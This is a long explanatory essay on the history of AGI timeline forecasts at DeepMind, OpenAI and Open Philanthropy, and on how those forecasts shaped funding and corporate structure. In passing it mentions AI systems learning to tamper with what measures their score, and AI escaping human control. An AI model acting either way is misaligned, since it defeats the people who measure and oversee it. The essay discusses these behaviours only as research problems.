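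DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013. Legg told Patel that this person would take the work only part-time, because giving up other research could have hurt his career. Legg also raised AGI and its risks in job interviews, partly to see how applicants reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future.

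In 2023 Legg gave a 70% chance that he and others would have worked out by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its makers intend. He also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. If the two are independent, there is at least a 15% chance that AGI arrives first. They may not be, since faster progress in AI could help safety research or leave less time for it.

When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more to advance safety or AI itself, Legg found it hard to say. He thought the company had given safety research some credibility by publishing on it for years. He also thought it had sped up AI progress somewhat, and that its Go program AlphaGo had changed some people's minds, but he expected others would have made many of the same advances before long.

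### The sale to Google

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, according to news reports. This solved the problem of funding such a long project. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. It first reported a profit for 2020, and even then almost all of its income came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent.

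DeepMind had no major consumer product of its own in these years. Hassabis said it helped Google use less energy in its data centres and improved Android phones' batteries. Its researchers spent years on Go, the strategy game StarCraft and the shapes of proteins. Legg later told Patel that AlphaFold, the protein program, was probably not on the path to AGI. DeepMind had pursued it because it was a chance to do something significant and the company had hundreds of researchers.

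The founders tried to stop the sale from giving Google sole control of AGI. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* that a contract gave the board ultimate control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google did not disclose the board's members. DeepMind's leaders also negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, such as one that nonprofit groups use. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Google had ended those talks without agreeing to such a structure.

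Since then DeepMind has become more closely tied to Google. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group built the Gemini models that Google sells. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new forum for essays about AGI, whose contributors do not speak for Google. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, who all hold senior posts at Google or Alphabet. The forum can air disagreements, but it does not replace the board the founders wanted.

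In 2014 the founders expected to need funding for another ten years or more, so the sale made sense. Their safeguards suited that forecast badly, because the safeguards would matter most when AGI was close, perhaps after 2025, but the founders had the most bargaining power before they signed. In the years between, AGI became far more valuable to Google, which gave Google more reason to keep control of it. Other people's fear of a Google-owned DeepMind also helped bring about OpenAI.

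### The forecast in 2026

In 2023 Legg told TIME that he had not changed his mind about 2028. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, had thought his prediction was crazy until that year, when they shortened their own estimates to between five and twenty years.

Legg has since distinguished between levels of AGI, including in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with Hannah Fry. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

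| Date | What Legg was forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 |
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2028 |
| 2023 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

The threshold has hardly moved since 2023, because minimal AGI is close to what Legg then called AGI. His test for it has become a little stricter. In 2023 he wanted people to look for typical human tasks that the machine failed, and by 2025 he wanted teams to search for months with full access to the system. His earlier statements are too vague to compare. In 2011 he complained that "human level" was vague, since any machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

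Legg's forecast has changed more than the repeated date suggests. Without new evidence, each year that passes without AGI should lower the chance that it arrives by 2028. His log-normal curve from the end of 2011, adjusted for AGI not having arrived by late 2023, gives about a 50% chance by the end of 2028, which is consistent with his 2023 statement. Adjusted to December 2025, the curve gives only about 36%. Legg still said 50%, so he had become somewhat more confident, unless minimal AGI is easier to achieve than what he had in mind in 2011.

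Hassabis has also moved his forecast earlier. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, but notes that other outlets gave different figures. Hassabis sets a higher bar than minimal AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He expects AGI by that standard sooner than Legg did in December 2025, when Legg's estimates implied full AGI in the early 2030s.

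In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. If it still hasn't arrived by 2029, that won't prove his old forecast wrong, because he gave it only a 50% chance, though he told Patel he was sure someone would say he had been wrong.

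## OpenAI: how a short timeline led to a for-profit company

In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to suggest a rival. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would own the technology and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December.

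Their exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's public replies to him. The founders wrote the messages at the time, but each side published the ones that helped its case, and some passages are redacted.

Altman's argument gives no date for AGI and would apply equally whether it arrived in 2025 or 2060. In February 2016, Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" rose every year, and that within two or three years it would probably pass 10% but might not pass 50%. Legg, at DeepMind, had similarly given human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 in a 2011 estimate. DeepMind had not built AGI by early 2019, which is weak evidence against odds as loose as Musk's. Musk may also have overestimated on purpose, since he added that he had found it far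 better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, was calmer. In response to Musk's odds, he said that nobody could build AGI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that top people produce those ideas, and that huge clusters of computers help but matter less. He had almost reversed that view seventeen months later.

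### Sutskever's forecast

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email titled "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). He began with the recent success of neural networks, which he called one of the earliest and simplest ideas in AI. He thought the idea had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware.

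He then argued that hardware limits what researchers can discover. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment runs longer, people struggle to keep it all in their heads, and if it finishes sooner, they use a bigger model. The largest model a laboratory can train in about a week therefore limits what it can discover.

Until recently that edge had been in much the same place for everyone, because nobody could make many chips work together on a single experiment. A university could keep up with Google, whose only advantage was running more experiments at once. Now researchers had learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000.

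Sutskever based the dates on a forecast about chips. He saw good reason to believe that AI hardware would get ten times faster every year for four or five years, because manufacturers were designing chips that did far more calculations in parallel. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be a real chance of waking up to AGI. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in which AI agents competed with one another in a simulated world. That adds up to six to eight years, or AGI between 2023 and 2025. He gave no probability, and "as little as" suggests that four years was the early end of his range.

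He therefore said OpenAI needed to increase its GPUs from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million a year to run them. It also needed to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020 and secure an overwhelming hardware advantage, perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially, though he thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

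The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that fast computers would lead to the right algorithm. Sutskever admitted that several key ideas were still missing, such as how a system could use familiar concepts in an unfamiliar situation. He trusted that researchers would find them once they could run the experiments, just as physicists would soon understand the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. But he based this on only about five years of success with neural networks.

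### How the dated claims turned out

| Claim | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware gets ten times faster every year | 2017 to 2021 or 2022 | Wrong: about eight times faster per chip over five years |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not met by December 2026 |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Met by October 2026 at the latest |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | First-place score at a world final in September 2025 |
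| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| No AI passes the Turing test | Until July 2020 | Correct |
| AGI, at the early end | 2023 to 2025 | No agreed AGI by the end of 2025 |
| AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware | None | Undecided |
| Safety solved "in broad strokes" (Brockman) | January 2021 | Not met |

Sutskever was nearly always too early, by about two years for chatbots and five or six for contests and theorems. The chatbot row is the most favorable to him if GPT-3 counts. OpenAI released it in June 2020, but it was a general text generator and most people couldn't use it. The contest date is when an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university programming teams, where the best human team solved 11. The theorem date depends on what counts as AI. A conventional computer program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the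 1930s, in 1996, so Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns. OpenAI's models had certainly done this by October 2026, when Altman discussed their proofs of problems such as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in Cheeky Pint's interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026).

The hardware forecast was the furthest off. Nvidia's leading AI chip went from about 125 trillion operations a second in 2017 to about 1,000 trillion in 2022, a roughly eightfold gain. A tenfold gain every year would have made it 100,000 times faster. Companies made up part of the difference by buying far more chips. Because chips improved more slowly than Sutskever expected, anyone who wanted to stay at the front would need even more money than he thought, which strengthened his conclusion.

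He also had the wrong method in mind. His email described reaching AGI through competition between agents, which OpenAI abandoned as its main approach after language models trained on large amounts of text overtook it. Today's language models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google had already published a month before his email. His broader claim, that more computing power would bring better results, has held up very well.

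GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI总裁* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview, Brockman said in September 2026 that OpenAI's previous model, its new one (Astra) or its next one would pass most people's threshold for AGI. If he is right, Sutskever's range was a year or more too early. Brockman also said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. At an assumed $50,000 each, including the equipment around them, 100,000 GPUs would cost $5 billion, so the $10 billion claim could be true of the final training machine. It would almost certainly be false of all the hardware OpenAI has used along the way.

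OpenAI's shorter forecasts from the same summer were more accurate for a video game than for a robot. In June Sutskever expected to master the one-on-one version of Dota 2 within a month, and OpenAI beat the world's best players in August. In July he expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube by September. In December 2018 Altman was planning to demonstrate this the following quarter, but OpenAI didn't do so until October 2019. Training worked well where a computer could simulate everything that mattered, but took much longer to carry over to real objects.

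In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. He didn't say what a broad solution would look like. In July 2023, two and a half years after that period ended, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that the company had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI.

### From a chip budget to a for-profit

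The day after Sutskever's email, Brockman met Musk to talk about a merger with Cerebras, and the conversation turned to what kind of organisation OpenAI should be. By Brockman's account, Musk said a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Brockman replied with a three-stage path. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit doing research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unknown date. When OpenAI's program won at Dota in August, Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

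They spent the following weeks negotiating over a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

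After the talks ended, OpenAI kept using Sutskever's figure of $10 billion. By November it had told Musk that it would eventually have to raise that much, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk thought the figure would scare donors away. In January 2018 the founders considered selling a cryptocurrency to raise $10 billion, but dropped the idea after OpenAI's safety staff expressed concerns and Musk withdrew his support.

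The timeline was also useful for raising money. In his January email, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Unlike donors, who need only believe that AGI matters, investors have to expect it soon enough to make a profit. Musk resigned as co-chair that February after concluding that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete with Google.

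In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new kind of company, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Altman wrote in a draft of the announcement that OpenAI had needed to grow much faster than planned and would have to raise many billions of dollars, which it had been unable to do as a nonprofit. The first investors could get back up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

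The draft also said that OpenAI would focus on developing new technology and work out how to make money after creating safe AGI. OpenAI did not keep to that part of the plan, and from late 2022 it had a large consumer product. In October 2025 it replaced the capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft received a 27% stake (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). The nonprofit still formally controls the company. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, meaning that money earned sooner counts for more.

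The nonprofit board's control was seriously tested once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Within days he was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. The board had the legal power to overrule the company's commercial interests, but it couldn't uphold its decision against staff and investors who wanted Altman back.

### How much the timeline explains

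Sutskever's forecast explains the for-profit only when combined with the fear of a rival. If chips got ten times faster every year at the same price, hardware that cost $10 billion one year would cost $1 billion the next. An organisation that believed this and could wait would put off its biggest purchases. OpenAI wanted to buy early because it expected Google to use the same hardware first. Fortune (2025) also describes keeping DeepMind from reaching AGI first as a big motivation when OpenAI was founded.

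Musk had suggested a for-profit even earlier. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched and well before anyone there thought it would need billions of dollars, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, because of how staff would be rewarded. Recruitment remained a problem, and in January 2018 Brockman wrote that pay was pretty much the only reason OpenAI lost people.

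OpenAI wasn't short of money for its immediate work either. Brockman wrote in his notes from November 2017 that it would need no more than $150 million in 2018, and that more money wouldn't make it move faster right then. He and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million that year, was unhappy about the move to a for-profit, and Altman mentioned that Karnofsky might offer $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Donations on that scale could have paid for a year or two, but not for what Sutskever expected OpenAI to need by 2021.

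The founders' dispute over control explains the timing of the for-profit better than the decision to create one. They agreed in the summer of 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit but fell out over who would run it, so it came in 2019, without Musk. Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money, and that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

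Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had a simpler motive, which was to get rich. Their best evidence was Brockman's private journal. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote the question in the title there days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman testified that his stake is now worth nearly $30 billion. OpenAI argues that Musk's side quoted the journal selectively, and points to passages in which Brockman worried that it would be wrong to convert the nonprofit without Musk. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had admitted to Musk and Altman that the idea of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions.

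The jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, so it never had to decide whether the founders had betrayed a charity.

Personal gain would have been a motive at any date, so it can't explain why the founders first discussed a new structure in the same week as Sutskever's email. The emails fit best with the explanation that the founders, already afraid of Google, believed AGI would need billions of dollars of hardware. Their short timeline made the need for money urgent. If they had expected AGI in 2045, they could have relied on donations for years and waited to see whether chips became cheap enough.

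The decision to seek investors was reasonable given what the founders knew, and later events support their reasoning, since training leading models did come to cost billions. The founders were much less careful about protecting the nonprofit's purpose once investors had money at stake. Brockman had warned in January 2018 that the moral high ground was OpenAI's biggest tool, and that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit in order to keep it.

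### Short timelines and slow takeoff

By 2023 Altman was arguing that it could be good for AGI to arrive early. In February, three months after ChatGPT came out, he wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to AGI would be safer than a sudden one, because people and governments could adapt and developers could learn from their mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. He added that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff.

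The case for wanting AGI early relies on the idea of a compute overhang, which is computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. Suppose someone discovers how to build AGI in 2040, when the world has vastly more chips than in 2025. They could run huge numbers of copies at once and improve them very quickly. If the discovery came earlier, progress would have to wait for factories to make more chips. Altman thought an early arrival would also make coordination easier. In 2023 only a few companies led the field, all of them Western, and most said they took the risks seriously.

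The argument for a short timeline holds only if early AI makes takeoff slower and the extra time during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. If takeoff were equally slow either way, a later arrival would be at least as safe, because people would have more time to prepare. If moving fast costs six months of preparation and adds three months to takeoff, a month during takeoff must be worth more than two months beforehand. That is possible, because during takeoff safety researchers would have powerful systems to study and to help with their work, and governments often act only when a danger is visible.

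Critics replied that a company can choose to move faster but can't choose a slow takeoff, because the technology largely determines takeoff speed. The short timeline is therefore much more certain than the slow takeoff that is supposed to justify it. They also doubted that the reasoning had come before the decision, because it recommended what OpenAI already wanted to do. OpenAI's later conduct gives the critics some support. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand global chip production, which someone worried mainly about an overhang would have little reason to want.

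Developers have also been slow to coordinate. The February 2023 statement said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. That May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers could jointly limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. Developers had still not agreed on any such limit when Altman and Brockman made a new proposal in November 2026. By then there were more competitors, including Musk's xAI. Models have improved in steps, and the public has been able to try many of them, which is the gradual experience Altman hoped for. It is still unknown whether progress beyond human level will be slow.

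### Four years to solve alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI said that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive before 2030, and it gave a new Superalignment team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

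OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge whether a model had behaved well, which they would not be able to do for a system much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To do this, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and search models automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in their internal workings. Finally, it would train some models to be misaligned deliberately to check that its methods caught them.

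This plan depended on Altman's slow takeoff, because the automated researcher would have almost no time to work if AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks. The deadline of July 2027 left two and a half years before the end of the decade, a sensible margin for a company that thought superintelligence might arrive by then. OpenAI also set a high standard for success by requiring its solution to convince other experts in machine learning and safety.

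Leike called the promised computing power the largest investment ever made in alignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew, because the promise covered only what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the total grew fourfold, the share would fall to 5%.

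Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". It is too early to judge the four-year goal, because its deadline is July 2027 and other groups are still working on the problem. In October 2026, Altman said that even keeping superhuman models inside a sealed test environment was an unsolved problem.

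OpenAI's leaders stopped giving the Superalignment team what it needed but continued to expect superintelligence soon, so a change in timelines can't explain why the company disbanded the team. OpenAI did not publicly report how much of the promised computing power the team received, and the team had to compete for chips with products that earned money.

### Whether OpenAI sped up the race

In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published email told Musk that OpenAI's plan to give AI away as open-source software would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything would help it recruit in the meantime. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, said that if OpenAI couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing its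 research, it might be helping Google for free.

The larger criticism is that OpenAI, which was meant to stop one company from controlling AGI, created the race it feared. In 2015 DeepMind had few serious rivals in trying to build AGI. OpenAI became one, bid up researchers' pay and then released ChatGPT, after which Google combined its two main AI laboratories. Some of OpenAI's senior staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. OpenAI had helped produce a race among four companies. In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the company's 2023 statement to an oil company promising to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future while it kept drilling.

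OpenAI's oldest defence is the one Altman gave in 2015, that somebody would build AI anyway. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle when AGI would arrive. Google had developed a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 and had chosen not to release it to the public. So the technology would probably have existed without OpenAI. But the rush of money and public attention that followed ChatGPT might have come later, though nobody has a good estimate of how much later.

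Brockman gave a second defence in 2016, when he wrote that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This is fairly persuasive if the main danger is a single person or company with too much power. It is much less reassuring if the main danger is AI itself escaping human control, because each extra competitor makes it harder for the others to slow down. Altman's supporters can also argue that ChatGPT made the public and governments take AI seriously years earlier than they otherwise would have, which gave people such as MIRI's staff a hearing they had not expected.

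In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which is close to that condition if DeepMind builds it. But the charter lets OpenAI decide which projects qualify, and OpenAI has not yet stopped competing with any of them.

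## Open Philanthropy: funding on a one-in-ten chance

Holden Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board in 2017 while its founders argued over a for-profit. He had the seat because of the grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation he ran. The foundation gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Karnofsky had come to AI from work on global poverty. In a 2014 conversation with MIRI, quoted in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he said he saw a path to doing a lot of good in Africa but none in the far future. Two years later he made AI risk a major priority for the foundation, although he still thought transformative AI might be more than a century away.

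### The 2016 argument

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a fully thorough investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that the result would be at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036.

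His definition was looser than most definitions of AGI. A system would count if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, or if it could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016 at about the same cost. Even AI that was good only at surveillance or weapons could qualify if its effects were large enough.

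Karnofsky put little weight on the published evidence. In the survey of AI researchers that he found most useful, the median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that people had answered without much thought. His main conclusion from his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's study of old forecasts was that researchers had been fairly cautious since the 1970s.

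Karnofsky relied most on long conversations with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were listing the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not, and looking for ways to make progress on each. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that anything on it needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, might be enough. Estimates from the people working on the list suggested a chance of 10% or more.

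Karnofsky admitted that this was thin evidence for such a large decision. The three researchers were close friends of his, nobody had published the list, and he worried about being in an echo chamber. He had asked 35 other AI researchers to talk to the foundation and 25 had, but a few prominent people he expected to be very sceptical had declined.

Karnofsky's companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the foundation's three usual tests of a cause: how important it is, how neglected it is, and whether money can help. The risks of AI were neglected because only a few organisations worked on them, and their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Musk had been the main funder of a research programme on AI safety but had turned his attention to OpenAI.

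His biggest doubt had been whether money could help. He had thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. That objection is weaker if AI arrives within 20 years. He had also come across problems researchers could already work on. For example, a system trained to get a high score might learn to tamper with whatever measures the score. Even if the research led nowhere, it would train people who might be needed later.

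The importance of the cause depended on the probability of transformative AI multiplied by what was at stake. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a grant that does good only in that case must do ten times as much good there to match a grant with a certain benefit. At 1%, it must do a hundred times as much. The best outcomes Karnofsky had considered in US policy were reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He judged that a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, with the risk of a global catastrophe, mattered enough more to outweigh the tenfold discount.

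An argument like this can justify almost anything if the stakes are high enough and the probability is invented. Karnofsky had made that objection himself in earlier years. In 2016 he answered that his investigation could have produced a lower number but didn't. He gave a chance of 5% or less to some other predictions that sounded about as likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

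He called 20 years "urgent" for a philanthropist because foundations often do best by supporting people and institutions for many years before any results appear. A foundation that waited until AI was clearly close would have had to rely on whatever researchers already existed.

Someone who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 could reach the same conclusion whether their median date was 2040 or 2100. But Karnofsky wrote that if he had thought the chance within 20 years was negligible, AI would still have been one of the foundation's focus areas, with a lower priority.

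Because he said "at least 10%", the forecast will be hard to fault even if 2036 passes without transformative AI. His guess about how AI would progress can be judged sooner, and it looks good, since a few general methods have led to progress on a very wide range of tasks.

### What the foundation paid for

In 2016 Karnofsky mainly committed his senior staff's time, since he saw few projects ready for funding. The foundation then tried to build the field. Dewey, who worked on the programme, said in *Potential risks from advanced AI* that it was "not a sure thing" that this was the right strategy, but that it at least gave the foundation something to measure.

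| Year | Recipient | Sum | Horizon it suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years | Long |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Short |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Long |
| 2018 | First seven doctoral fellows in AI | $1.1 million over five years | Long |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years | Medium |

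A student who started a five-year doctorate in 2018 would finish in 2023, with 13 years to work before 2036 but almost none if AI arrived in 2024. The Berkeley centre also trained students, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) supported an institute whose theory would take years to finish. The Georgetown centre, which advises American officials on AI and security, could be useful within a year or two, and more useful as its staff moved into government.

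The OpenAI grant was the clearest bet on advanced AI arriving early. It bought a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, which would matter most if the company made critical decisions during those years. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

Hoffman, a blogger, argued that OpenAI didn't need the money, since its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, and that it was really getting the foundation's endorsement. One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* partly agreed. The commenter recalled that Altman had offered the seat as a friendly invitation, and denied that OpenAI owed its existence to the grant. But OpenAI later reported receiving only about $135 million in donations, more than a fifth of it from the foundation, so the money probably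 did help.

The foundation also disclosed a conflict of interest. Amodei, who had helped shape its views on AI timelines, worked at OpenAI by then. Karnofsky shared a house with him and was engaged to his sister.

There is little public evidence of what the seat achieved. According to the same discussion, Karnofsky made room for worries about safety and governance and got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. In 2019, while he was on the board, OpenAI took on investors. The foundation's seat ended when he left in 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the decisions that made OpenAI influential. Helen Toner of the Georgetown centre, a former employee of the foundation, joined the board that year and in 2023 voted to dismiss Altman.

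Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2022 that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had done more harm than good. He thought it had set some useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 would have had much less reason to make the grant, since a few years of influence over a start-up would probably have faded by then.

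### How the biological anchors model worked

The foundation still had no detailed forecast when Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, began building one in 2019. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that her conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". For each future year, her model compares how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with how much a developer could afford.

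She estimated the first quantity by comparing AI with biology. She didn't know which comparison was right, so she used several, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain does from birth to adulthood, adjusted because machines learn less efficiently | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
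| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and slow feedback | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, covered the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

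The horizon is how long a system must run before its performance can be judged. This takes about a second for a model predicting the next word, but might take years for one learning to run a company. Cotra estimated how much computation a brain does per second, assumed a network of similar size, and used measured trends in machine learning to estimate how many examples it would need. The computation needed for training is the computation per second, times the seconds per example (the horizon), times the number of examples. A horizon a thousand times longer therefore requires a thousand times more computation.

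She then projected three trends. Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A dollar would buy twice as much computation every two and a half years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, after which spending would grow more slowly. With her starting figure of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020, these projections give about 4 × 10²⁶ operations for a $1 billion run in 2025, close to the largest training runs of that year.

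For each year, the model calculates the chance that training is affordable under each anchor, then takes the weighted average of these chances. Cotra's result was a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She didn't try to model events that might interrupt progress, such as new regulation.

The 15% supported Karnofsky's claim from four years earlier. The median added something he hadn't needed, and it became the number most people remembered.

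### Why Cotra moved the date

In August 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036 and moved her median to about 2040. Her main reason was that she now thought AI would only need to automate most AI research, rather than do nearly all scientific work as she had pictured before. If AI research then went ten times faster, ten more years of work would take one year.

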